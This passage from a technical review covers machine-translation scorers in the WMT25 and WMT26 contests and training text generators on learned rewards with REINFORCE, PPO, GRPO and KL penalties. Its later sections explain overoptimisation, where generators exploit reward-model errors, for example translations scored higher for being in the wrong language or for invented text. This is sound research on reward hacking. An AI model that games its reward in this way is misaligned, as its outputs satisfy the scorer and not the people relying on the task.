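Here N is the number of systems, and p is the p-value from a test of whether system i is better than system j, computed once from the human ratings (h) and once from the scorer's output (m). It is close to 0 if i is clearly better, close to 1 if j is clearly better, and 0.5 if they are tied. For example, if the human ratings give a p-value of 0.02, the scorer gets 0.92 for that pair if its p-value is 0.10, 0.52 if its p-value is 0.50, and 0.07 if its p-value is 0.95, which strongly favors the wrong system.

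Two scorers, deliberately given only part of the input, show what a poor result looks like. One reads only the source text and the other reads only the translation. The source-only scorer must give all translations of a segment the same score, so its segment accuracy of 0.193 is the share of pairs that raters scored as equal. A scorer that ordered translations at random and never declared a tie would be right on half of the remaining pairs, or about 40% of all pairs. At system level, the source-only scorer reached an SPA of 0.509, which is what a scorer gets if it scores all systems equally.

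### Scorers trained on past ratings

COMETKiwi and MetricX are the best-known trained scorers that can work without a reference, and both are regression models. COMETKiwi starts from InfoXLM, a multilingual encoder that reads the source and the translation, and learns to predict direct assessments. The WMT25 version learned from ratings that WMT collected between 2017 and 2019 and from a separate corpus of rated translations. COMET-22, which also reads a reference, learned from the same ratings.

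Google trained MetricX-25, its single model for scoring translations with or without a reference, in two stages on ratings from 2015 to 2023. In the first stage, the model learned to predict standardised direct assessments. In the second, it trained on a mixture of MQM scores and raw direct assessments rescaled to MQM's range of 0 to 25. This order lets the model learn from the plentiful but rough direct assessments before it adjusts to the scarcer MQM scores, which come from experts.

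### The 2025 results

According to *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026), xCOMET and MetricX-24 were the two strongest reference-based scorers in the 2024 contest. Both had learned from human ratings and did better than fixed metrics such as chrF. The 2025 results were quite different. The table gives averages over the 14 language pairs with references.

| Scorer | Method | Reads a reference? | Systems (SPA) | Segments (accuracy) |
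|---|---|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | Compares word vectors | Yes | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Compares characters | Yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | Compares words | Yes | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| COMET-22 | Trained on ratings | Yes | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| MetricX-25-Ref | Trained on ratings | Yes | 0.727 | 0.539 |
| MetricX-25-QE | Trained on ratings | No | 0.681 | 0.524 |
| COMETKiwi | Trained on ratings | No | 0.526 | 0.484 |
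| TASER-Ref | Prompted model (o3) | Yes | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| TASER-No-Ref | Prompted model (o3) | No | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| GEMBA-v2 | Prompted model (GPT-4.1 mini) | No | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted model | No | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 | Prompted model | No | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| Translation-only scorer | Trained on ratings | No | 0.572 | 0.494 |

At the segment level, the three best scorers were YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore, all fixed metrics that compare the translation with a reference. At the system level, prompted language models did best, and GPT-4.1 came first without a reference. COMETKiwi did worse at both levels than the scorer that isn't given the source, so what it learned about checking a translation against its source helped little on these texts. This may be partly because its training ratings come from years when translation systems were weaker and made cruder errors.

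Lavie and colleagues call the success of the fixed metrics surprising and say it needs more analysis. They point out that the source texts were deliberately difficult, that segments were longer and fewer than before, and that the language pairs were more varied. Replacing SPA with ordinary pairwise accuracy hardly changed the system results.

The way WMT counts ties probably explains much of the language models' low segment-level scores. Claude 4 was right on 35% of pairs, less than the 40% expected from random ordering, yet its averages ranked systems very well, so its individual scores must carry some information. Prompted models tend to give round numbers, and if a model gives two translations 85, that counts as an error whenever the rater's scores differ. The threshold can turn small gaps into ties but cannot break existing ties. GEMBA-v2, also a prompted model without references, came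 within 0.025 of YiSi-1. The conclusion in the title of the WMT25 findings, that "references still help", is true of this measure, but the size of the fixed metrics' lead over language models is partly an artefact of how ties are counted.

A scorer's own significance test can also be misleading. When one translation system leads another by 0.87 BLEU points, there is an 80% chance that the difference in BLEU is statistically significant. The lead must be 3.0 points for there to be an 80% chance that human ratings also differ significantly.

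### The measured gain from a reference

chrF and GPT-4.1 differ in many ways besides whether they use a reference, so comparing them doesn't isolate the reference's effect. Three pairs of scorers in the contest come closer to isolating it. MetricX-25 and TASER each have a version that uses references and one that doesn't. COMET-22 and COMETKiwi were trained on the same ratings, but they have different base models and designs.

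Some of the translation systems had been tuned to raise scores like these. Lavie and colleagues therefore repeated the system-level comparison on systems that very probably had not been tuned this way, mostly general language models and public translation services.

| Comparison | Gain, all systems | Gain, untuned systems | Gain, segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-25, with and without a reference | 0.046 | 0.002 | 0.015 |
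| TASER, with and without a reference | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.050 |
| COMET-22 over COMETKiwi | 0.183 | 0.219 | 0.055 |

A reference improved all three scorers at both the system and segment levels. But for the two scorers that can be compared closely, the system-level gain almost vanished when the tuned systems were excluded. MetricX-25 rose from 0.681 to 0.747 without a reference, and only from 0.727 to 0.749 with one. So in ranking systems, the reference helped mainly by protecting against translations optimised for the scorer. The organisers did not repeat this analysis on single segments, where the reference gave TASER a substantial gain of 0.050.

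References can also show which language or script the user wanted. Some systems wrote Serbian in the Latin alphabet when the task called for Cyrillic, and raters gave these translations close to zero. The organisers tested how well each scorer could find translations rated below 10 out of 100. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged translations that were rated this low with the share of low-rated translations that were flagged. On Serbian, TASER scored 23% without a reference and 56% with one, while MetricX-25 scored 51% either way. A second human rater scored 86%.

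### Searching for the highest score

Deutsch, Dror and Roth objected that a reference-free score defines its own generator, which always picks the highest-scoring output. A translation system can search for that output while translating, because it already has everything it needs to compute the score. It can't do this with a reference-based score, because the best output depends on a reference it doesn't have. A reference-free score also favours systems that resemble the generator it defines. They concluded that researchers should use reference-free scores to diagnose systems and not to measure progress.

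UvA-MT, an entry in WMT25, scores a translation by the probability a language model assigns to it. The same model was also entered in the translation contest, so it was scoring its own translations. UvA-MT's SPA was 0.466, below that of the scorer that doesn't use the translations at all, and it fell to 0.374 on the untuned systems.

COMETKiwi and MetricX learned from human ratings and should be less vulnerable, but choosing the translations they score highest can still select text in the wrong language. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026, *In the Blind*) needed substitutes for missing references, so they had seven models translate 3,277 documents with various prompts. From up to 26 candidates per document, they kept the one with the best average rank under MetricX-24 and COMETKiwi. A language identifier flagged 154 of the chosen translations as being in the wrong language, though nine of these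 were in Indonesian and had been mistaken for Malay. Of the 198 translations meant to be in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian. Of the 198 meant to be in Belarusian, 50 were in Ukrainian and 13 in Russian. Another 13 translations were in Russian instead of Armenian, even though Armenian has its own alphabet.

The scorers could not detect that a fluent and faithful Russian translation was useless to a reader of Kazakh, and the Russian candidates were probably better as translations than the Kazakh ones. Kanojia and colleagues fixed this by subtracting 3p from a candidate's standardised score, where p is the language identifier's confidence that the language is wrong. This penalty removed every flagged document and barely worsened the MetricX score. It solves the problem for selection only when the identifier is right, and it penalises some correct Indonesian translations.

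The final selection also illustrates the worry about similarity. It used only MetricX and most often chose TranslateGemma, a translation model that, like MetricX, comes from Google. TranslateGemma was chosen for 809 documents and GPT-5.5 for 764. Kanojia and colleagues warn that the candidate systems may have been tuned on the same kinds of scorers. When WMT's raters later judged the selected translations, those from the leading commercial models matched the strongest systems in the contest. Where the selector had favored other models, the results were up to 17 ESA points worse.

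Learned scorers that use a reference have this problem too. COMET-22 uses one, but its SPA still rose by 0.060 when the organisers removed the tuned systems, about as much as MetricX-25's did without references. BLEU's SPA didn't change, presumably because few developers now tune their systems on BLEU. The objection therefore applies to any scorer that developers optimise against, although it is strongest for one that needs only the source. Whether it rules out such scores as training rewards depends on how training uses them.

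### References that mislead

The case for using references depends on their quality, which is easy to check because WMT's raters score references the same way as the systems' output. Kim and colleagues report that in the MQM campaigns of 2022 and 2023, the reference ranked first for five of six language pairs. In 2024 it ranked first for none of the three pairs. The two English-German references came sixth and ninth of 19, and the English-Spanish one came eighth of 15. Raters marked at least one error in 19% to 87% of the reference segments, depending on the language pair.

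Kim and colleagues then deliberately damaged the references and measured how the scores of the same translations changed. Replacing the reference with a neighbouring sentence from the same document worsened MetricX-24's score by an average of 7.1 points on its 25-point scale. A scorer that relied mainly on the source would have given the translations about the same scores as before.

The paper's main result is that no metric detects wrong names in a reference. But with wrong names in the reference, chrF scores rose by an average of 43 points out of 100. Changing a few names can't make a reference so much more similar to someone else's translation, so the altered references, which a language model wrote, must have differed from the originals in other ways. The findings about names are unreliable until someone explains this increase.

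In WMT25, the reference was clearly the best translation for five language pairs but ranked in the middle for English-Russian, English-Chinese and Czech-German. The SPA of YiSi-1, chrF and BLEU was 0.15 to 0.16 lower on those three pairs than on the other five. COMET-22's SPA was only 0.04 lower, and the SPA of several prompted models that used no reference was up to 0.20 higher. This is consistent with poor references making the scorers that depend on them less accurate. But the five pairs with excellent references include Estonian and Icelandic, which language models handle less well than Russian, Chinese or German, so part of the language models' improvement must come from the difference in languages.

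For a developer who wants to train a generator, it often doesn't matter whether scores are better with a reference, because most of the available inputs don't have one.

### The 2026 round

WMT26 stopped using references translated from scratch. WMT (2026) announced that the references would be machine translations that people had corrected, or synthetic references selected automatically, and that scorers could ignore them. Raters used a new form of ESA, contrastive ESA, in which they see several translations of a text at once. The segment-level measure now correlates the difference between two translations' scores with the difference between their human ratings, so it rewards scorers for getting the size of the difference right.

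*Hy-MT3* reprints some of the results for the eight language pairs that WMT gave priority, next to those of Tencent's own scorer, TransRubric.

| Scorer | Reads a reference? | Systems (SPA) | Segments (correlation of differences) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransRubric, using Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | 0.920 | 0.744 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, prompted | No | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | No | 0.920 | 0.735 |
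| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| xCOMET-XXL | Yes | 0.822 | 0.540 |
| BERTScore | Yes | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| COMETKiwi | No | 0.724 | 0.426 |

Prompted models without references now lead at both levels, and their lead is larger on segments, where they had lagged in 2025. Better language models are one reason. The new measure is probably another, since an occasional tie lowers a correlation only slightly. Corrected machine translations may also be less useful as references than independent human ones. The table doesn't show how much each cause contributed, and it includes only the rows Tencent chose to reprint. The title of the organisers' findings also says that "compact open models are competitive quality evaluators", but the only open model among the reprinted prompted scorers, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, scored just 0.510 on segments.

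COMETKiwi came last among the reprinted scorers, well behind chrF. Researchers still use it widely as a reward, so its weakness on current translations matters. The table uses the 2022 version, but larger successors exist. When Kanojia and colleagues tested one of these on the WMT25 ratings, it picked the better of two translations of a segment 56.6% of the time, compared with 58.3% for MetricX-24.

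### Languages with few ratings

A scorer trained on ratings learns least about languages for which WMT has collected few or no ratings. It may also learn that translations into a certain language are usually poor and then give a good one too low a score. Lavie and colleagues describe this tendency and report that trained scorers also do worse in unfamiliar domains. For Bhojpuri, a language of India and Nepal, some systems produced a mixture of languages, and these translations still passed the automatic filter that selected translations for people to rate. A second human rater had an F1 score of 78% at identifying Bhojpuri translations rated below 10, compared with 58% for COMETKiwi, 45% for MetricX-25 without a reference and 39% for GPT-4.1.

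Scorers had no references for English-Maasai or English-Italian in 2025. On these two pairs together, MetricX-25 had an SPA of 0.594, practically the same as the 0.593 of the scorer that reads only the translation. GEMBA-v2, which prompts a general model and so doesn't need ratings in each language, reached 0.764. Not needing those ratings seems to be an advantage here, although it's hard to judge Maasai alone from an average of two such different languages.

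Even a prompted scorer needs some rated translations, at least to choose the prompt and check that it works. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, had none for Northern Sámi, which WMT added in 2026, and neither of them speaks it. They took 2,000 segments of Northern Sámi text, left half unchanged, and damaged the rest with punctuation errors, missing or extra words, and pieces of the source text. Such a test can show whether a model detects obvious damage, but not whether it detects a fluent mistranslation. It could not show them whether a newer language model would judge Northern Sámi translations better than the one they had chosen, so they entered both in the contest.

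## Training a text generator on the learned reward

With a reference-free reward, a generator can train on inputs alone. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a chat assistant, uses only the prompts from a public preference dataset. The assistant writes its own answers, and a publicly released reward model scores them. The generators in *EnGRICH* also trained on only the questions from HelpSteer3.

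### The training loop

In each round, the generator writes one or more outputs for an input x, and the reward model, whose own weights stay fixed, scores them. As in REINFORCE, an update then makes outputs that scored better than expected more probable and the others less so, and the next round samples from the changed generator. For K outputs, the update moves the generator's parameters θ in the direction

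$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

Here π_θ(y|x) is the probability the generator gives to output y. The gradient points toward parameters that make y_i more probable, and the advantage A_i measures how much better y_i scored than expected.

If nothing held the generator back, it could drift into text unlike anything the raters had judged, where the reward model's scores mean little. Stiennon and colleagues therefore trained on a penalised reward:

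$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

The starting generator, π_0, had learned to imitate references. The penalty is β times the natural logarithm of the ratio between an output's current probability and its probability under π_0. Averaged over the generator's own outputs, this equals β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from π_0, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The researchers set β to 0.05. If a 30-token summary has become 22,000 times as probable, which takes only a 1.4-fold increase per token, the logarithm is about 10 and the penalty is about 0.5. The penalty also discourages the generator from writing nearly the same text every time.

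The generator that would maximise the average penalised reward has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β at 0.05, a lead of 0.1 in reward multiplies the odds of one summary over another by e², or 7.4, and a lead of 1 multiplies them by about 485 million. The penalty therefore leaves a lot of room for change, and training usually stops well short of this optimum. But the starting generator still matters, because a text that it would practically never write needs a very large reward to become likely.

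Training methods differ mainly in how they estimate the expected score. Stiennon and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in which a separate value network learns to predict the reward, and they started this network as a copy of the reward model. Training ran for a million summaries and took about 320 GPU-days for the 6.7-billion-parameter generator.

Many recent projects use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs no value network. The generator writes a group of outputs for the same input, and each output's advantage is

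$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_K)+\varepsilon}$$

Suppose four translations of a sentence score 0.80, 0.76, 0.74 and 0.70. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.036, so the advantages are about 1.4, 0.3, −0.3 and −1.4. Dividing by the standard deviation gives every input a similar influence on training but also magnifies tiny differences. Scores of 0.755, 0.751, 0.749 and 0.745 would give almost the same advantages, even if the differences were only noise. The constant ε, often 0.0001, prevents this only when the scores are practically identical.

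### Summarisers trained on the 2019 reward

Böhm and colleagues trained two summarisers on their learned reward and asked people to rate the summaries they wrote. Kreutzer and colleagues, a year earlier, had not asked people to rate their trained generators' output.

The first, NeuralTD, builds a summary by copying sentences from the article. It starts from scratch on each article, tries many selections and learns which ones the reward model scores highly. The researchers added a bonus of 0.5 for each of the article's first three sentences that the system selected. They chose this value after reading summaries made with bonuses from 0.1 to 0.9.

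Five people rated summaries of 30 news articles on a scale from 1 to 3. The two comparison systems also copied sentences but were trained on ROUGE.

| System | Reward | Average rating | Share of articles rated best | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralTD | Learned | 2.52 | 70.0% | 39.6 |
| Refresh | ROUGE | 2.27 | 33.3% | 40.0 |
| ExtAbsRL, copying only | ROUGE | 1.66 | 6.7% | 41.5 |

People ranked the systems in the reverse of their ROUGE order. ExtAbsRL produced the longest summaries, which tends to raise ROUGE scores at these lengths. Four of its 30 summaries contained redundant sentences.

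NeuralTD's lead over Refresh is statistically significant (p = 0.009), but the three systems choose sentences in different ways, so the reward may not be the only cause. The bonus probably helped too, since raters in a later study by Stiennon and colleagues gave high scores to the opening sentences of news articles. Böhm and colleagues did not ask people to rate a version without the bonus, or the three opening sentences on their own.

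Their second experiment better isolates the effect of the reward. The full version of ExtAbsRL selects sentences and passes them to a separate network that rephrases them. Reinforcement learning trains only the sentence selection. In the original system, each new sentence receives a reward based on ROUGE. Böhm and colleagues replaced this with the change in the learned reward when the sentence is added to the summary, and also used the learned reward for the finished summary. Three people rated summaries of 20 articles.

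| Reward | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Average rating | Share of articles with the higher rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 40.9 | 17.8 | 38.5 | 1.75 | 15% |
| Learned | 39.2 | 17.4 | 37.5 | 2.20 | 75% |

Summaries produced with the learned reward were rated higher on 15 articles, lower on three and the same on two. The difference in ratings is significant (p = 0.006), and the number of highly redundant summaries fell from six to two. However, the test was small, with only 20 articles and three raters. It also limited the harm a flawed reward could do, because the rephrasing network stayed the same. A flawed reward could lead the system to choose poor sentences, but it could not teach the system to write badly.

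### Summaries of Reddit posts

Stiennon and colleagues ran a larger test, with a generator that wrote every word of its summaries itself. Raters preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the learned reward to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time. They preferred those from a model ten times its size, trained only on reference summaries, 43% of the time. For a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on the reward, the figure was about 70%.

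Part of this gain came from the trained models writing longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered the larger model's figure to about 65%, and length explained about a third of its lead over a supervised model of the same size. On a seven-point scale, raters gave the top overall score to 45% of the larger model's summaries, 23% of the references and 20% of the supervised model's summaries. The summaries improved most in how much of the post's important information they covered.

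The larger model also summarized news articles well, although neither it nor its reward model had trained on news summaries. Raters scored its summaries almost as highly as those of a same-sized model trained on reference news summaries, even though its summaries were only about half as long.

These results are much stronger than those from 2019, but the researchers had trained and supervised the raters who supplied both the training comparisons and the final judgements. The test therefore shows that the generator learned to satisfy this group's standards, which other readers might not share. It also doesn't show that rating texts is a better use of people's time than writing them. The comparisons took thousands of hours, and the researchers could not collect an equal amount of carefully written summaries for the supervised models, which had to learn from whatever Reddit users had written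 under their posts.

### Translation trained on source text alone

Garcia-Estrada and colleagues applied GRPO to NLLB-200, Meta's translation model for about 200 languages, in versions with 600 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They trained on about 1,000 English sentences without translations. The model went through them three times and wrote 12 translations of each sentence, which COMET-Kiwi and LaBSE scored. They froze the original weights and trained only a small set of added weights (LoRA), so one graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory was enough.

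Scores rose for all 13 target languages at both model sizes, as measured by chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts matching words and was not used in the reward. The gains ranged from 0.08 points for Arabic with the smaller model to 5.03 for Traditional Chinese with the larger one.

For comparison, the researchers also trained the model with standard supervised learning on the same sentences and their reference translations. The table shows the smaller model's chrF++ gains for some of the languages.

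| Language | Score before training | Supervised, one pass | Supervised, three passes | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional Chinese | 16.6 | 3.74 | 5.67 | 5.07 |
| Tibetan | 23.4 | 1.43 | 2.85 | 3.01 |
| Basque | 52.7 | 1.10 | 2.48 | 2.93 |
| Bengali | 49.8 | 1.07 | 2.15 | 1.99 |
| Swahili | 60.3 | 1.18 | 2.70 | 1.88 |
| Yoruba | 24.3 | 1.28 | 1.56 | 0.97 |
| Arabic | 54.7 | 0.41 | 1.27 | 0.10 |
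| Average of all 13 | | 1.13 | 2.08 | 1.67 |

The learned reward did better than one supervised pass in nine languages, but better than three supervised passes in only three languages. Three passes are the fairer comparison because training on the reward also took three passes, with 12 translations to generate each time, although the paper presents the one-pass comparison as the one with similar computation. The learned reward still achieved 80% of the average supervised gain without using any reference translations. Differences of a few tenths of a point mean little, because another table in the paper gives different gains for the same model, such as 3.94 for Traditional Chinese.

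Human annotators noticed only the largest improvement, which was in Traditional Chinese. For each of four languages, one bilingual annotator compared 50 pairs of translations from before and after training, without knowing which was which. The Traditional Chinese annotator preferred the new translation in 68% of pairs and the old one in 8%. The Turkish, Polish and Bengali annotators had no significant preference. The Bengali annotator chose the old translation slightly more often than the new one (31% against 20%), although chrF++ had risen by about 2 points. Traditional Chinese is also a special case, because NLLB-200 tends to confuse it with Simplified Chinese and so started from an unusually low level.

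Arabic translations hardly improved with the smaller model, and their score fell by 0.13 when the researchers trained on 10,000 English news sentences instead. They suggest that the model was already good at Arabic and that COMET-Kiwi can't score Arabic word forms reliably. The second explanation is doubtful, because when they tested the combined reward on translations of known quality, it ranked the Arabic ones more accurately than those of any other language. However, that test used artificially damaged translations, which may be easier to rank than the model's real candidates.

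Training failed more severely for Tibetan, whose score fell from above 20 to below 2 after 10,000 steps. The 12 candidates for each sentence had come to receive almost the same score, so dividing by the standard deviation turned trivial differences into large updates. COMET-Kiwi could also barely rank Tibetan translations (its correlation with quality was 0.12, compared with at least 0.81 for every other language), so half of the reward was close to noise. Keeping an earlier version of the model avoided the collapse.

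The paper concludes that gains are largest where the original model is weakest, but this rests mostly on Traditional Chinese. Across the other 12 languages, the larger model tended to gain more where its starting score was higher (rank correlation +0.67). However, scores in different scripts are hard to compare, and 12 languages are too few to establish a rule either way.

The strength of the drift penalty, β, made little difference in tests on Basque and Traditional Chinese, where setting it to 0 worked about as well as setting it to 0.05. The researchers attribute this to LoRA, which restricts how much the model can change. Another possible reason is that their training formula stops rewarding a change in a translation's probability once that probability is 20% above or below its starting value, which limits drift even without a penalty. These limits did not prevent the Tibetan collapse,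 however.

### Where references remain

All of these projects used references somewhere, even though the reward itself needed none. Stiennon and colleagues derived their generator, reward model and value network from a model trained on references, and they penalized the generator for drifting from that model. Because the reward needed no references, reinforcement learning could draw on 287,790 posts, whereas supervised training could use only the 123,169 posts with a suitable summary.

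The rephrasing network in Böhm and colleagues' second summariser had learned from reference summaries. The system also stopped adding sentences once the summary reached 1.2 times the length of the reference. As written, this rule requires a reference for every article, but a fixed limit could easily replace it, since the rule was meant to match the usual length of the original system's summaries. NeuralTD had no such rule, but a fifth of the summaries used to train its reward model were references.

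Garcia-Estrada and colleagues' two scorers, like NLLB-200, depended on translated text, so the method may fail for a language that is missing from their training data. The researchers probably also used references to decide when to stop training. They tested the model on 100 sentences every 50 steps, kept the best version, and reported the "best chrF++", which is calculated by comparing translations with references. A developer with no translations would have to pay people to check the output or rely on the reward, which may keep rising after quality starts to fall.

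### Whether accuracy predicts the result of training

Training a generator is expensive, so developers usually choose a reward model by how often it agrees with human labels. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* tested this practice by training one generator for each of nine reward models. Meta's chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and the researchers used each reward model to choose among them. They then trained a copy of Llama on each set of choices with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes chosen answers more probable relative to rejected ones. The generator produces no new answers during DPO training.

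Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous chatbots, cast 12,190 votes on the results. The table uses figures from LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*. Accuracy is how often the reward model predicted which of two answers to a hard prompt a person chose. The rank correlation measures how well the model's average scores ordered 20 chatbots.

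| Reward model | Accuracy | Rank correlation | Arena score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| None (the original chat model) | | | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
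| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

Accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor of the Arena score, with a correlation of 0.71 in this table. With only nine reward models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. Accuracy in a reward model's weakest categories predicted the result better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. LMArena's explanation is that a generator can exploit any area where the reward model is weak.

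A reward model's rank correlation over whole chatbots did not predict the quality of the generator trained on its reward. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked the 20 chatbots best, but the generator trained on its reward was no better than the original model. This is another example of the difference between scoring individual outputs and ranking whole systems.

The gains were modest. Four of the nine generators scored slightly below the original model, though within the margin of error. The best generator led the original by 38 points, which corresponds to winning about 55% of votes against it.

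Later tests used the full training loop, in which the generator keeps writing new outputs, and the reward model's accuracy predicted the results less well. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, a suitable base model mattered more than a high benchmark score. Results were also worse when the reward model had been trained on different kinds of prompts than the generator. A large improvement in the reward model may still help. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a generator trained with a new 4-billion-parameter reward model averaged 38.2 on four automatic benchmarks, compared with 31.6 for one trained with an older 8-billion-parameter reward model. The new reward model agreed with people on 75.6% of comparisons.

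The training algorithm can matter more than the reward model. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter chat model on the same reward with two algorithms. PPO raised its score on Arena Hard, a test of difficult prompts, from 55.7 to 58.6, while REINFORCE raised it to 85.0. Their version of REINFORCE samples four answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the average of the other three. The researchers suspect that PPO did worse because its value network made biased predictions. GPT-4-Turbo judged the answers and may have favored those from the REINFORCE model because training had made them about 27% longer, but that model also led by a wide margin on a benchmark that corrects for length.

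Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) ran the most systematic test of whether more accurate reward models lead to greater improvement from training, using 13 reward models and four language models (*When Errors Can Be Beneficial*). The rank correlation between accuracy and improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward, so the result concerns agreement with ArmoRM rather than with people. They found similar trends when they used a GPT model as the judge.

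Their theory explains why some errors do no harm. In a simplified setting, the push an output receives in training is its probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 0.001, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.1, and all other answers have a reward of −1. The average reward is about −0.82, so both answers have large advantages, but the push on the mediocre one is 89 times as strong. The generator can then get stuck on the mediocre answer for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gave that answer −1 would be less accurate, but it would lead the generator to the best answer sooner. Mistakes about answers the generator almost never writes have little effect.

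Shang and colleagues therefore proposed a measure of accuracy in which a wrong ranking does not count as an error if the worse answers still score below the generator's average. This measure usually predicted the results of training better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with those results could still be weak.

The result can also depend on when training stops. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares generators trained using two judges, a 4-billion-parameter language model trained to judge answers and the same model before that training. When the judges reasoned before deciding, the trained judge's generator peaked at a rating of 803 but fell to 501 by step 460, when the untrained judge's generator was rated 542. When the judges gave only a verdict, the trained judge's generator stayed ahead throughout. In a separate experiment with successive versions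 of a judge, the most accurate version did not produce the best generator.

*R-Align* (2026) compares two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that had similar accuracy on three benchmarks. The researchers used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter chat model, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B, the chat model kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and following instructions, but with RRM-32B, its average score on those tests collapsed.

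## How training exploits errors in the learned reward

The collapse of the chat model trained with RRM-32B is typical of overoptimisation, the stage of training when the learned reward keeps rising but quality, as judged by people, falls. Researchers often treat overoptimisation as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### How rare errors take over

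A reward model learns from ratings of texts that earlier systems wrote. If those systems rarely made a certain mistake, the ratings contain little evidence about it, and a reward model that scores texts with that mistake too highly can still do well on test data from the same systems. Training then moves the generator towards whatever the reward model scores highly, so the mistake can become common.

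An example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this. For one prompt, a generator writes a good answer (true quality 0.9) 49% of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 49% of the time and a bad one (0.4) 2% of the time. The learned reward is 0.6 times the true quality, plus 0.4 for an irrelevant feature that only the bad answer has, so the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. Over the generator's own answers, reward and quality correlate at 0.82, compared with 0.53 for Böhm and colleagues' reward model. The table shows the generator that maximises the average penalised reward for three values of β, the strength of the drift penalty.

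| β | Good answer | Mediocre answer | Bad answer | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 75% | 2% | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

At first, training mostly replaces mediocre answers with good ones. Once few mediocre answers are left, the generator can raise its reward only by writing more of the bad answers that the reward model overrates.

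Training on an imperfect reward doesn't always reduce quality. A constant error is harmless (*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, 2026), and random error mostly is too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) work out the case in which the reward is the true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed. If the two have equal variances, an output that scores 2 points above average has an expected quality 1 point above average. The reward overstates the gain, but a higher reward still means higher expected quality. Quality falls only if the errors are larger for the kind of output that training favours. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well beyond the point where it helps.

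Errors among the highest-scoring outputs matter most. In a theoretical analysis, *Chasing the Tail* (2025) found that reversing the ranking of the best outputs did little harm while the generator stayed close to its starting point, but quality collapsed as the generator moved away. A reward that ranked only the top 10% correctly was almost as good as a perfect one after moderate training. That result assumes that the reward model confuses bad outputs only with each other, but in practice some bad outputs score higher than good ones.

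### Translations in the wrong language

He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, documented such a case in detail. They first trained translation systems on references and then repeated a simple loop:

1. Draw 1,024 source sentences, without translations.
2. Let the current system write eight translations of each.
3. Score them with the reward model and keep the best of each eight.
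4. Train the system on the translations kept, as if they were references.

One of their reward models was COMET-QE-DA, a version of COMET-QE fitted to direct assessments. It gave these scores to three translations of a Chinese heading into English:

| Translation | Fault | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky:" | None | 2.84 |
| The same words, then five invented rules for sensible drinking | Invented text | 5.60 |
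| "So trinkt man Red-Label-Whisky:" | German, not English | 4.58 |

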